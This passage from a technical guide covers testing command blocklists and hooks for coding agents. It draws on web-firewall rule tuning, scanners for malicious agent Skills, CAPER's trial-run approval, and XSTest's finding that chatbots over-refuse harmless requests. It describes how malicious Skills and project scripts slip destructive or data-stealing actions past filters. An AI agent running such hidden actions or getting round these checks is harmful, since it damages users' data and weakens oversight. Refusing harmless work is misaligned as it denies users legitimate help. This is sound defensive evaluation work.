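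Policy cases still belong in the test set. The author should record the expected result (block, allow or ask) and who decided it, so that a later maintainer doesn't mistake a deliberate block for a false positive.

### Scoring both halves

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested defences on 60 pairs of Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. Each pair consists of a malicious Skill and a benign twin that runs with the same task and workspace. The overlook rate is the share of malicious Skills that a defence lets through, or 100% minus recall. The overkill rate is the share of benign Skills that it blocks, which is a false positive rate measured on look-alikes. The same scoring can be applied directly to shell commands.

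They applied both measures to Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Each scanner first analyses a package without a language model, then sends any package that passes to a language model.

| Scanner | Overlook rate | Overkill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, first stage only | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Cisco, both stages | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| SkillSpector, first stage only | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| SkillSpector, both stages | 1.7% | 53.3% |

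SkillSpector let through 1 of 60 malicious Skills, while Cisco's scanner let through 11. But SkillSpector also blocked 32 of the 60 benign Skills, against 12 for Cisco's. A test with only malicious Skills would have missed these false positives and put SkillSpector far ahead. SkillSpector's first stage alone blocked 53% of malicious packages and 45% of harmless ones, so it was not much better than chance at telling them apart. Neither scanner is better on both measures, so a buyer would have to weigh the two kinds of mistake with something like the cost rule given earlier.

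A pair is a better test when its two members match closely. The median difference is one line across 30 of the pairs, but more than 400 lines across 12 others, which come from a different collection. A scanner could separate those 12 by a feature unrelated to the attack, so a good score on them is weaker evidence. Close matches are easy to make for shell commands, because changing one token is usually enough.

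Chatbots have been tested in a similar way. *XSTest* (2023) collected harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. The paper attributes this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. A blocklist made up of certain words has the same weakness by design. `pkill python` would make a good test case for any rule that contains `kill`.

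### Collecting harmless commands

Writing a pair for every rule is the first step. However, these pairs cover only the look-alikes their author thinks of, and someone who forgot that `terraform` contains `rm` when writing the rule will probably forget it again when writing the test.

#### Program names and dictionary words

A computer can find such words without any imagination. In Bash, `compgen -c` lists the commands available on a machine, and many Unix systems have a word list under `/usr/share/dict`. For a rule about `dd`:

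```
compgen -c | grep dd | sort -u
grep dd /usr/share/dict/words
```

The first line finds programs such as `ldd` and `useradd` if they are installed, and the second finds words like `address` and `middle`. A short script can then put each word into a realistic command as part of a branch name, file name, `npm` script name or commit message.

The script should also join the pattern to other words with hyphens, dots and slashes. A rule that uses `\bdd\b` doesn't match any plain dictionary word and gives false positives only on joined forms such as `dd-report.csv`. For patterns that contain a flag, the script can add a prefix and hyphen to every word that starts with the flag's letter, which for `-f` produces names like `my-frontend`.

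Placing 300 words in four positions each produces 1,200 test commands within seconds, but these are not 1,200 separate pieces of evidence, because a rule that fails on one word will usually fail on most of the others for the same reason. The output is a list of faults to investigate, and the percentage of commands that fail is not meaningful.

#### Real histories

Logs of what agents and developers have actually run contain combinations that no one would invent. They also show how often each command occurs. Replaying them through a new filter takes four steps:

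1. Extract the commands together with the directory in which each one ran.
2. Remove passwords and access keys, which turn up in command histories more often than people expect.
3. Pass the text of each command to the filter without running it.
4. Read every command that the filter would have stopped and label it harmless or dangerous.

The fourth step takes much less work than labelling the whole log. Suppose the log has 5,000 commands and the filter stops 60, of which 55 turn out to be harmless. Dangerous commands are rare, so nearly all the 5,000 are harmless and the false positive rate is about 55 in 5,000, or 1.1%. Even if the filter missed 50 dangerous commands, the rate would still be about 1.1%. This step doesn't measure recall, because nobody has read the commands that passed.

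Repeated commands should stay in the log used to calculate the everyday rate. If agents run `npm test` 400 times, all 400 harmless passes count. The collection of look-alikes needs only one copy of each command.

#### Public collections

A team without logs can start from published commands. *NL2Bash* (2018) contains Bash commands that freelancers copied from web pages and paired with English descriptions. Of 12,609 pairs, 9,305 remained after filtering. All the commands fit on one line, so the collection has no here-documents, which cause much trouble when agents write files from the shell. The frequency of each command also reflects what people write about on the web rather than what they run at work.

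The English descriptions in NL2Bash are a doubtful basis for labels. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) reports errors in 102 of 224 pairs that other researchers had selected by hand from the dataset. Anyone who labels a command as harmless should read the command itself rather than rely on its description.

The same paper has a test set that is more useful to a filter's author. It contains 300 tasks, each with two different commands that do the same job. If a filter blocks one command in a pair and passes the other, at least one decision is probably wrong. This check finds inconsistencies without labelled commands, but a person still has to work out which decision was wrong.

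*NL2CMD* (2023) is larger, with 71,705 commands, but a program generated them. Each one ran in a virtual machine and finished without an error within half a second. They are therefore valid but not necessarily harmless, since a deletion also finishes without an error. They can reveal odd collisions between patterns and flags, but not how often those collisions occur.

All three collections contain commands meant for people. The coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected are closer to the commands an agent's filter has to check, and a team's own logs are closer still.

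### Recording harmless cases next to the rule

Several tools let an author store test cases in or beside the rule itself, so that whoever edits the pattern sees them.

| Tool | The rule must catch | The rule must not catch | When the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Hook | `Block()` | `Allow()` | On the command `capt-hook test` |
| Codex | `match` | `not_match` | When Codex loads the rules |
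| Semgrep | `ruleid` | `ok` | On the command `semgrep --test` |
| ESLint | `invalid` | `valid` | With the rule's other unit tests |

Captain Hook pairs each sample command with an expected result. The following constructed example is modelled on a test in Captain Hook's file of command rules, with a commit message added:

```
tests = {
    Input(command='git commit -m "Explain git push --force"'): Allow(),
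    Input(command="git push --force-with-lease origin topic"): Allow(),
    Input(command="git push --force origin topic"): Block(),
}
```

The file's harmless cases are `--force-with-lease` and an ordinary push. Its regex handles both correctly, but when used as a plain search it also matches the commit message described earlier. A filter can therefore pass a test set that includes harmless cases but omits an entire class of false positives. The six classes described earlier are a convenient checklist for finding such gaps.

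The test file also lists `rm -rf build/` as a command to block. This reflects a strict policy, and a team with a looser one would have to change both the rule and the expected result.

A harmless test case is worth writing only if some plausible version of the rule would wrongly block it. On Captain Hook's *Testing* page, an example rule blocks `rm\s+-rf`, and its harmless case is `ls -la`. Even a rule that searched for the bare letters `rm` would pass that test. Another example on the page does use the bare pattern `rm`, and its only test is that the hook stops `rm -rf /`. If the hook searches the whole command, it would also stop `terraform plan`, because `terraform` contains `rm`.

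The same test format works for code filters, because an author can supply a file name and its new content instead of a command. `Block()` can also check the text of the refusal message, which helps keep the suggested alternative up to date. Older tests in Captain Hook can refer to a recorded session by name, but the library skips these tests if the recording is missing, so maintainers should check how many tests ran as well as how many failed.

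#### Codex

OpenAI's *Rules* describes `match` and `not_match` as optional unit tests inside a Codex rule. OpenAI still calls the whole rule format experimental. With such tests, the forced-push rule described earlier might look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", ["-f", "--force"]],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push --force origin main"],
    not_match = [
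        "git push --force-with-lease origin topic",
        "git push --follow-tags",
    ],
)
```

Codex checks these examples whenever it loads the rules, so an author can't forget to run them. But a `not_match` entry isn't always a harmless command. OpenAI's example is a GitHub command that does the same job as the `match` commands but has a flag in a different position, so the rule can't recognise it. In a blocking rule, such an entry would record a command that the rule should block but doesn't. A comment beside each entry can show whether the rule is right to ignore the command or is just unable to catch it.

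`codex execpolicy check` tests a command against one or more rule files and prints the strictest decision and every rule that matched. Listing every match helps fix false positives, because if two rules block the same harmless command, narrowing only one leaves it blocked.

#### Semgrep and ESLint

Semgrep is a static analysis tool whose rules describe patterns in source code. Its test cases are comments in a sample file, each on the line before the code it refers to. This constructed sample follows one in Semgrep's *Testing rules*, for a rule that flags `eval` unless its argument is a fixed string:

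```
# ruleid: insecure-eval-use
eval(user_input)

# ok: insecure-eval-use
eval("1 + 1")

# todook: insecure-eval-use
eval(safe_get_user_input())
```

The rule must flag the first call and ignore the second. It wrongly flags the third, whose input is already safe, and `todook` marks this as a known, unfixed mistake. Without such a label, rule authors tend to delete the inconvenient test or leave the suite failing until people ignore it. However, Semgrep prints "All tests passed" even for a file that contains known mistakes, so a team that uses `todook` should count those entries periodically.

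ESLint, which checks JavaScript, keeps two lists of code samples for each rule, named `valid` and `invalid`. For a rule about shell commands, `regex.exec(text)` would go into the first list and `child_process.exec(userInput)` into the second. typescript-eslint's *Rule Tester* explains that in a version of the test tool for TypeScript, a valid case can be just a line of code, while an invalid case must also state the expected errors, so harmless cases are easier to add. ESLint also lets a developer mark a single case to run alone, which helps with debugging but hides every other failure if the mark stays in the file.

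### What a clean result shows

Suppose a filter passes 50 harmless commands without a wrong block. Its true false positive rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of passing n independent commands is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

If a filter blocks none of the n harmless look-alikes in a test, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 5.8% for n = 50 and 1.0% for n = 300. The bound is about 3 divided by n. The table also gives the bound for a test with one wrong block.

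| Harmless commands tested | Upper bound with no wrong block | Upper bound with one wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The earlier target of at most one task in 20 with a wrong block allows a false positive rate of about 0.13%. To support a claim that a filter meets this rate, an evaluator needs to run about 2,340 harmless commands with no wrong blocks. If the filter has 30 patterns, the corresponding limit for each is 1 in 23,000, which would take about 69,000 commands to test. Most teams can test the overall rate but will never have enough data to test each pattern.

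A defence that blocks no benign runs in a small test may still block some in use. RuntimeTickets, which Gao and colleagues propose in the paper of the same name, blocked none, but their 95% interval for its rate of wrong blocks extends to 9.2%, which corresponds to a sample of 38 runs. (Their interval is two-sided and uses a different formula, so it is wider than the table would suggest.) A simpler defence in the same experiment, a fixed list of permitted destinations, blocked 2 benign runs, or 5.7%. If the two defences had the same true rate, both wrong blocks would still fall on the simpler one about 23% of the time. The experiment's evidence that RuntimeTickets stops more attacks is much stronger than its evidence that RuntimeTickets causes fewer wrong blocks.

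The count of false positives also depends on how a wrong block is defined. Gao and colleagues count a benign run as blocked only if the defence refuses a valid delivery to the right recipient and lets none through. Other refused requests in the same run don't count. This sensibly measures whether the user got the result, but a filter's author who also cares about retries would count every refused harmless command.

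#### Commands from the same session

The formula assumes a random sample of independent commands, but 300 commands from an agent's log rarely meet that assumption. At about 50 shell commands per session, they come from only six sessions, perhaps all on one project. If that project never uses Docker, even a larger sample from it would contain no evidence about Docker commands.

A more cautious evaluator can apply the formula to sessions instead of commands. Six sessions without a wrong block give an upper bound of 39% for the share of sessions that have one. This is a much weaker bound than 1% of commands, but it is often closer to what the evidence supports. Ten commands from each of 30 sessions would be a better sample than all the commands from six sessions.

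### Look-alikes and everyday commands need separate scores

None of these bounds applies to hand-picked look-alikes. Their author chose them because a rule might fail on them, so they measure where a rule is weak. The everyday false positive rate also depends on how often each kind of command occurs:

```
everyday rate = w1 × q1 + w2 × q2 + ...
```

Each w is the share of harmless commands that belong to one kind, and each q is the chance that the filter blocks a command of that kind. Testing look-alikes gives the values of q, but the values of w have to come from a log of real work.

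A rule can score better on a look-alike test yet wrongly block more commands in practice. In a hypothetical test of six harmless look-alikes, version A of a rule wrongly blocks only `git push --force-with-lease`, while version B blocks the other five, which include a commit message and a search for old commands. A scores better on this test. But if a team's agents use `--force-with-lease` in 0.2% of their commands, and the other five kinds together make up 0.01%, A causes about 20 wrong blocks per 10,000 commands and B about one.

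A random sample of everyday commands can miss a rare false positive that a look-alike test can find in a second. If a look-alike occurs once in 10,000 commands, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing it. The evaluator would see no false positives, and the fault would surface months later, when the filter blocked someone's overnight job.

An author therefore needs both sets and should report their results separately, because a combined percentage changes whenever someone adds a few more clever test cases.

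### Counting per rule and keeping old mistakes

A filter's overall error rate can hide one very bad rule. RuntimeTickets reports an example involving missed attacks rather than false positives. Cisco's scanner let through 18.3% of malicious Skills overall, but none of the 36 designed to send data out, 4 of the 8 that made destructive changes, and all 3 that switched off safety checks.

A blocklist report should list, for each rule, the number of look-alikes tried, the number wrongly matched, and the wrong matches in the everyday sample. A rule with no look-alikes of its own is untested, even if the whole filter has passed a thousand commands. The evaluator should run each rule alone and then the complete filter, because an exception in one place can change the result of a rule elsewhere.

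Every wrong block that a user reports should become a permanent test. The test should include the exact text of the command, since a small difference in spacing or punctuation can change whether a regex matches. It should also name the rule that blocked the command and explain why the command was harmless. A shortened version with only the text that triggers the match makes the fault easier to understand, but the test should keep the original too, because shortening may remove a second cause.

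Each false-positive report should also produce a test with a similar but dangerous command that the filter must still block. If the filter wrongly blocked `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the dangerous command could be `rm -rf /`. That test would fail if someone fixed the false positive by simply removing the rule.

The evaluator can't use these old mistakes to measure the false positive rate after the fix, because the maintainer changed the rule until it stopped blocking them. A fair estimate requires commands that weren't used to write the rule. One simple method is to develop rules on last month's log and test them on this month's.

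### A trial that logs without blocking

The final check is to run the new rule on live work without letting it block anything. In a coding agent this takes only a small change to the hook. As Anthropic describes the process, a hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and the session's ID, and it can log them before it returns a decision. A constructed script for a trial in Claude Code might look like this:

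```
#!/bin/bash
input=$(cat)
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command' <<< "$input")
match=false
grep -qE '\brm\s+-[rf]' <<< "$command" && match=true
jq -c --argjson match "$match" \
  '{session_id, cwd, match: $match, command: .tool_input.command}' \
  <<< "$input" >> ~/filter-trial.jsonl
exit 0
```

The script uses `jq`, a program for reading structured text. It records every command, whether or not it matches, because calculating the false positive rate requires the number of harmless commands as well as the number of wrong matches. It also records the current directory, which often shows whether a deletion was harmless. The log will contain any secrets that appear in commands, so it needs the same protection as those secrets.

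The last line matters because exit code 0 with no output leaves the ordinary permission rules in force. An "allow" decision would skip their prompts and make the agent less safe during the trial.

Some hook libraries can also warn without blocking. In Captain Hook's *Hooks & Events*, `evt.warn` lets the action proceed and adds a message for the model. This is a reasonable second stage but a poor way to measure false positives, because the message, unlike a silent log, may change what the model does next.

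In a silent trial, a rule logs matches without blocking them, so the agent runs its command and moves on, and the log shows one match. If the rule blocked the command, the agent might retry and hit the same rule again. An evaluator should therefore treat a single wrong match in the log as a possible series of blocks.

The new rule gives no protection during the trial, so older rules should stay active. For the few commands that could destroy something irreplaceable, the author may prefer to block from the first day and accept some wrong blocks. For the rest, the trial should last for a set number of commands rather than a set number of days. The target of 0.13% requires 2,340 harmless commands, or about 47 average sessions, which a busy team may complete in a day or two and a single developer in several weeks.

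## Tuning a filter in use: the case of web application firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website for signs of attack. Many of them use the same free rules, the CRS (originally short for Core Rule Set) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which its maintainers have tuned in public for years. The *CRS Documentation* promises attack detection "with a minimum of false positives". Some of the rules look for shell commands, and the project's issue pages contain many reports of ordinary English triggering them.

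### Looking for commands in ordinary text

A coding agent's filter checks a line that is about to run in a shell, whereas CRS checks searches, comments and form fields, very little of which reaches a shell. The danger comes from badly written websites that build shell commands from visitors' text. If a site passes the name of an uploaded picture to a shell without precautions, the semicolon in `foo.jpg;uname -a` ends one command and starts another.

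The firewall has no information about what the site does with the text, so its rules look for shell syntax in every field. The comments in Debian's *REQUEST-932-APPLICATION-ATTACK-RCE.conf*, a copy of the command rules from version 3.3.9, explain the method. Rule 932100 looks for a semicolon, a pipe, a line break or another sign that can start a new command, followed by a name from a list of Unix commands. Rule 932150 covers fields that begin with a command, so it doesn't require such a sign.

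English often meets both conditions, because writers use semicolons and many Unix commands are everyday words. *Improve System Command Injection rule (932100)*, an issue opened by lifeforms (2016), collects the maintainers' early complaints about this. Lifeforms is the user name of Walter Hop, who later co-led the project. The issue includes match counts for 37 words from the list. Six of them, `cmd`, `sc`, `su`, `sh`, `dir` and `nc`, account for half of the 515 matches, while `time` has 5 and `rm` has 16. These are raw counts, not rates, but they suggest that very short names cause more trouble than recognisable English words.

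Later reports show that very little text can trigger a match. Lightrun, a website that copies issues from software projects, has three: *copy, time and more false positives* from 2021, *FP on 932150 (PL1) with payload "ping" and "time"* from 2022, and *Rule Id: 932150 false positive on time keyword*.

| Text in the field | Rule | Characters at fault |
|---|---|---|
| `time he came` | 932150 | `time` at the start of the field |
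| `ping tests broken` | 932150 | `ping` at the start of the field |
| `time warner` | 932150 | `time` at the start of the field |
| `a hero; more than` | 932100 and 932110 | `; more than` |

On Unix, `time` measures how long another program takes to run, `ping` checks whether another computer responds, and `more` displays a file one screen at a time. Rule 932110 is the Windows counterpart of 932100. The third phrase was a search query, and the visitor got an error page instead of results.

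### What the maintainers changed

In 2022 the maintainers decided to remove the problem words from rule 932150. One of them explained in the issue about `ping` that they had little time and were balancing the risk against false positives and upkeep. The rule therefore no longer catches real uses of those commands at the start of a field. Losing `time` matters more than losing most of the other words, because `time` runs whatever command follows it. A narrower proposal in the 2021 issue treats `time` as an optional prefix to the listed commands, so `time ls` would match because of `ls`, but `time he came` would not. Claude Code's permission rules handle wrappers such as `timeout` in much the same way.

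The deletion helped only users of the new version. In cPanel's *OWASP 3.3.2 and "ping" with rules 932150 and 1234123447*, a user whose request contained `/ping` noted that the change existed only in the development version. The change wouldn't have helped this user, because a different rule had blocked the request. Version 3.3.9, from the older line, still lists `ping` in a continuation of rule 932100, so the made-up phrase `server down; ping tests broken` would match there.

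Another fix is to require certain characters after the word. In version 3.3.9, rule 932100 matches `more` only if a space or an angle bracket follows it. That excludes "more" at the end of a field or before a comma, but it also misses some commands that stand alone. It prevents few false positives in prose, because a space follows almost every English word. In `a hero; more than`, the space before "than" satisfies the condition. The 2021 issue suggests looking for dots and slashes instead, since a real `more` command usually names a file.

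Rule 932100 also distinguishes `cat` from `Cat`, so a sentence that begins with "Cat" doesn't match. This reduces detection very little, because Unix normally treats the two as different names.

The 2016 issue proposes sorting the commands into three groups. Commands with few false positives would stay in the default rules. Those with many false positives would move to a stricter, optional level if they pose little danger, or get a separate, more careful regex in the default rules if they pose great danger. Moving a command to a stricter level removes its false positives for most sites, but those sites also stop detecting that command.

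### New command rules in version 4

Version 4 came out in 2024 and brought many of the false positives back. *CRS version 4.0.0 release candidate 2 available* (Howe, 2023) announced a late test version, and the maintainer Christian Folini replied that new false positives were the biggest remaining problem. He blamed "hundreds and hundreds of rule changes" and asked the community to help with testing because the team had little website traffic of its own.

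By June 2024 the OWASP CRS issue list had a label for "the many reports on FPs with the new unix rce rules in v4" (FP stands for false positive and RCE for remote command execution). One report with that label, made two years after the decision to remove `time` from rule 932150, concerns the words "time express" in a data field. In another report on the list, a rule matched `; PG` in the text a browser sends to identify itself. Browsers separate the parts of that text with semicolons, so every part looks like the start of a command.

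Reports of false positives continued in later releases. In *ModSecurity + CRS 4.19.0 blocking JSON POST*, a user reported to BunkerWeb that a command rule had matched a natural-language field beginning with "Make", because `make` is also a program that builds software. The capital letters in `Make` and `PG` suggest that these newer rules ignore case, unlike rule 932100.

The new rules did not keep the earlier deletion of a word or the attention to case. A regression test with `time he came`, applied to every command rule instead of one, would have caught at least the missing deletion. Anyone who rewrites a coding agent's blocklist risks losing earlier fixes in the same way.

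### Paranoia levels

The optional levels grew out of an early count of noisy rules. Folini, writing on the website of the security company netnea, searched the configurations of more than 100 services for exceptions that administrators had written to silence rules in version 2.2. He sorted the rules by how often such exceptions occurred:

| False positives | Rules |
|---|---|
| None or hardly any | 184 |
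| Few | 40 |
| Frequent | 18 |
| Very frequent | 11 |

The "very frequent" rules had exceptions in about half the services or more. The two groups with the most frequent false positives make up 29 of the 253 rules, or 11%. Of the rules for system commands, one caused frequent false positives and two caused few.

Folini calls his count of exceptions "no hard science". A dozen administrators had written the exceptions in different styles, some services were tuned much more closely than others, and he added large and small sites together. The method also counts exceptions rather than false positives, so it misses the false positives from a rule that nobody wrote an exception for. The project replaced these rules years ago, so the figures can't serve as a current rate. They do support starting with the few worst rules, because most of the 253 needed hardly any tuning.

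Based on this finding, version 3 introduced four paranoia levels. Each level includes the rules of the level below and adds more aggressive ones. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* describes level 1, the default, as designed to produce few false positives, ideally none. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, the rules at level 4 detect almost every possible attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic.

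A site's owner chooses the level based on what the site has to protect. OWASP CRS's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021) describes a large company that used level 1 for services without customer data, level 2 for services with names and addresses, and level 3 for online banking. According to the article, a high level without tuning can lead to customer complaints, after which managers may switch the rules off altogether.

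Levels work only if each rule is in the right one. Hop (2022) reports in *CRS Version 3.3.4 and 3.2.3 fix a regression* that a security update accidentally activated some level 2 rules at level 1, which risked false positives for sites using the default level. The project published a fix the next day. Version 4 deliberately moved some rules from level 3 to level 2, so a site that stays at level 2 can get new false positives after upgrading.

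### Adding up scores

CRS gives each request a score that starts at zero. Each rule match adds points, and a final rule blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. By default, a critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2, and the threshold for incoming requests is 5.

The table applies these values to two constructed requests and two of the reported phrases. The last column shows the result if an administrator raises the threshold to 10.

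| Request | Matches | Score | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak sign | 1 warning | 3 | passes | passes |
| Two weak signs | 1 warning, 1 notice | 5 | blocked | passes |
| `time warner` | 1 critical | 5 | blocked | passes |
| `a hero; more than` | 2 critical | 10 | blocked | blocked |

Scoring helps with rules whose matches mean little on their own. An old CRS rule counted special characters, and Folini writes in another netnea post that UUIDs, long identifiers full of hyphens, were a major source of its false positives. The rule scored only as a warning, so a UUID alone would not reach a threshold of 5.

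The command rules score as critical, so at the default threshold any one of them can block a request. Raising the threshold to 10 lets the search for `time warner` through, but it also lets through any real attack that triggers only one critical rule.

The last row shows another weakness of adding points. The Unix rule and the Windows rule both match `; more than`, so the same characters count twice, for a total of 10 points. Adding points measures suspicion fairly only if the matches are separate evidence. According to CRS's comments, sites that don't run Windows can safely disable the Windows rule, which would halve this score.

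#### Lowering the threshold in steps

Folini also uses the score to decide which false positives to fix first. In netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, he advises administrators of a busy site to start with a threshold of 10,000, which no request will reach. They then write exceptions for the highest-scoring harmless requests, lower the threshold and repeat.

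His exercise uses 10,000 harmless requests to a website at paranoia level 4. To provoke the rules, he filled the site with articles about database attacks and searched it for database commands. The requests produced more than 28,000 false alarms, very unevenly distributed:

- 5,014 requests scored 0.
- 3,562 scored exactly 5.
- 1,424 scored more than 5, including six with a score of 171.

The firewall would have blocked 49.9% of these harmless requests at the default threshold of 5, and 14.2% at a threshold of 10. Folini designed the test to trigger false positives, so these rates don't represent everyday traffic, but they show how much one setting can change the result.

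Only seven requests score above 93, six at 171 and one at 144, so exceptions for those seven are enough to lower the threshold from 10,000 to 100. Starting with the highest-scoring requests suits a filter with a threshold, but it is less useful for an ordinary blocklist, which has no scores and blocks a command on a single match. For a blocklist, the number of wrong blocks per rule is a better guide to what to fix first.

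### Exceptions for one rule and one field

An exception can switch off a rule for the whole site or only where it causes trouble. Current advice from OWASP CRS (2026) is to limit an exception to one path and one field. Its example is a text editor whose content sets off a rule against malicious scripts. The same form would fix the search for `time warner`:

```
SecRule REQUEST_URI "@beginsWith /api/v1/query" \
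    "id:1002,phase:1,pass,nolog,\
    ctl:ruleRemoveTargetById=932150;ARGS:q"
```

The first line selects requests whose address begins with `/api/v1/query`. The last line stops rule 932150 from checking the field `q`, which holds the search text. The rule still checks every other field and page, and all other rules still check `q`. The alternative, `SecRuleRemoveById 932150`, would remove the rule from the entire site.

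Even a narrow exception reduces protection, because rule 932150 no longer catches any command in that field. The `time` prefix proposed in 2021 would reduce protection less, but it requires changing the rule itself, and an administrator who edits the project's files has to repeat the edit after every update.

Frustrated users tend to widen exceptions. The BunkerWeb user tried to exempt individual fields and, as a last resort, removed rule 949110 for the affected address. That rule compares the total score with the threshold, so without it, requests to that address are never blocked for their score, however high.

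#### Deciding what deserves an exception

A match on a familiar field isn't necessarily a false positive. In a workshop, Folini once demonstrated how to write an exception using an alarm that turned out to come from a real attack. A later account on netnea describes a move to version 4 in which the administrator often had to ask an application's owners whether a request was legitimate, because knowing the firewall was not enough to tell.

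For a while, the same administrator saw no false positives from version 4. The new version had renamed the variables that hold the scores, so the log recorded a zero for every request. When false positives suddenly disappear, there is therefore reason to send a known dangerous test request through the filter and check that the log records it.

Sometimes a false positive can be fixed by changing the sender instead of the filter. OWASP CRS recommends checking whether a program can stop sending an unusual header before weakening the rule that blocks it. Folini has had little success persuading developers to change their software. A coding agent is much easier to change, because a line in its instructions can tell it to write documents with its file-editing tool and not through the shell.

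#### Exceptions after an update

Exceptions refer to rules by number, but version 4 of the OWASP CRS removed some rules, partly because they were prone to false positives, and renumbered, split or moved others (OWASP CRS, 2026). An exception for a number that no longer exists has no effect, so the old false positive may return under a new number. Keeping an exception that still works but is no longer needed weakens the filter for no benefit.

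Administrators can translate their old exceptions or start without any. OWASP CRS recommends starting fresh if nobody remembers why the exceptions exist, and translating them if they are numerous and well maintained. Either way, the new rules should first run for one to two weeks without blocking. Rarely used functions need a manual test, since ordinary traffic may not reach them in that time.

The safest way to update a firewall's rules is to keep the old version blocking while the new one only records what it would have done. A plugin from netnea can run both versions in the same firewall, compare their decisions, and then move traffic to the new version by percentage. A coding agent's hook could do the same with two versions of a blocklist. Reviewers would then need to read the log carefully only where the two versions disagree.

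### Measuring false alarms on ordinary text

The project now has tools for finding collisions before users do. OWASP CRS's *CRS Toolchain* lists the command `fp-finder`, added in May 2024. It compares a list of words with an English dictionary and prints those the dictionary lacks, so the words it leaves out are the ones likely to occur in prose. This check won't find every problem, because `cmd`, which had the most matches in 2016, isn't an English word.

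OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* asks rule writers to include positive and negative tests. The test program, *Go-FTW*, has a `no_expect_ids` setting for rules that must not trigger. In one example, a request for a page with `id=123` must not trigger a rule against database attacks.

Go-FTW can also send a large collection of ordinary sentences through the rules and report the share that match, in total and for each rule. The user chooses the language, the source, the number of sentences and the paranoia level. In a sample run, a rule against database attacks matches "People having immunotherapy or other continuing antibody treatments for cancer", a sentence that hardly any author would think of as a test case.

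Published results are scarce and don't cover the current command rules:

- Lightrun's *Rule 942200 triggers a substantial number of false positives* reports 28,342 matches in a collection of Wikipedia text. If the "1M" in the collection's name means a million sentences and each match is a different sentence, the rate is about 2.8%. The rule looks for database attacks, not shell commands.
- Wallarm's *Testing ModSecurity for false positives by books texts* describes a test with 899 books, sent line by line at level 1. The firewall blocked 9,846 different lines, or about 11 per book. A book has thousands of lines, so the rate is probably well below 1%. Wallarm sells a competing firewall and chose the test.

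Text from books and encyclopedias also differs from what visitors type. It contains few short searches such as `time warner`, which matter most for a rule that checks the start of a field. For a coding agent's filter, logged commands would replace these texts.

### What carries over to a coding agent's filter

Graded strictness also suits command and code blocklists. The level should depend on what the agent can damage. A team could run a few rules that rarely cause false positives in a disposable container, add more on a developer's own machine, and use the strictest set where the agent has access to production systems. A test should confirm which rules are active at each level, since Hop's case shows that a release can activate the wrong ones.

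Narrow exceptions also suit command blocklists, and dcg's exceptions for one exact command are already about as narrow as CRS's. Each rule also needs a stable identifier for exceptions to reference, and the tool should warn when an exception refers to a rule that has been renamed or deleted.

The word lists are much less useful for a coding agent's filter. CRS cannot reliably tell whether `time` is a program or a noun because it receives only a fragment of text. The agent's filter has the whole command line and can split it as the shell would, which shows whether `time` is in the position of a program name. English prose then causes problems mostly in quoted arguments and here-documents.

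Adding up weak signs needs the most care. A firewall can require several rule matches before it blocks a request because attacks often set off many rules, but a single short command can destroy something irreplaceable and match only one. Suppose a command filter adds 5 points per match and blocks at 10. If a command that deletes a live database matches one rule, it scores 5 and runs. Raising the threshold to 10 to stop wrongly blocking `rm -rf node_modules` would therefore also let the database be deleted.

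A rule against irreversible damage should therefore block on its own, whatever the total score. Scores are better suited to actions that someone can undo, where two or three weak signs together might justify asking the user. The expected-cost rule supports the same division because it sets a separate threshold for each kind of damage, while a total score has only one threshold.

The filter should also reset the total to zero for each command, as CRS does for each request. If 1 in 100 harmless commands scored 2 points and the filter kept a running total over a session, an agent would reach a threshold of 5 after about 300 harmless commands on average, so a long overnight job would be blocked just for its length.

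## Deciding when text matching should not have the last word

The command `make clean` runs whatever a project's Makefile lists under `clean`. In one project it may delete only `build/`, but in the example from Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier, it deletes the source code in `src/` and the git history.

No text rule can be right in both projects, because the two command lines are identical. The same problem affects `npm test`, `./deploy.sh` and any other command that runs code supplied by the project. To handle these commands well, a filter needs either information from outside the command or a way to limit the damage they can do.

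### A trial run before the decision

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, an approval system that runs each proposed command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off. It records changes to files, attempted connections and output, and shows the agent nothing yet.
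3. It condenses the recording into a short report, which includes excerpts of changed text and notes any reading of password files such as `.env`. The median report is 0.9 KB long, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

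In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the Makefile had the command drop three tables as well. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database, ran only the migration script and finished the task without losing data.

### The same command with and without harm

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects and paired each with a safe twin to measure wrong blocks. In each dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested work but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The safe twin has the same request and command, but its tool does only the requested work, so blocking the command that starts the tool is always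 a false positive.

| What decides | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every command runs | none | 71.6% |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| A model that reads only the command | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| The same model with the whole dialogue | 61.8% | 17.6% |
| The same model with the dialogue and predicted effects | 61.8% | 3.9% |
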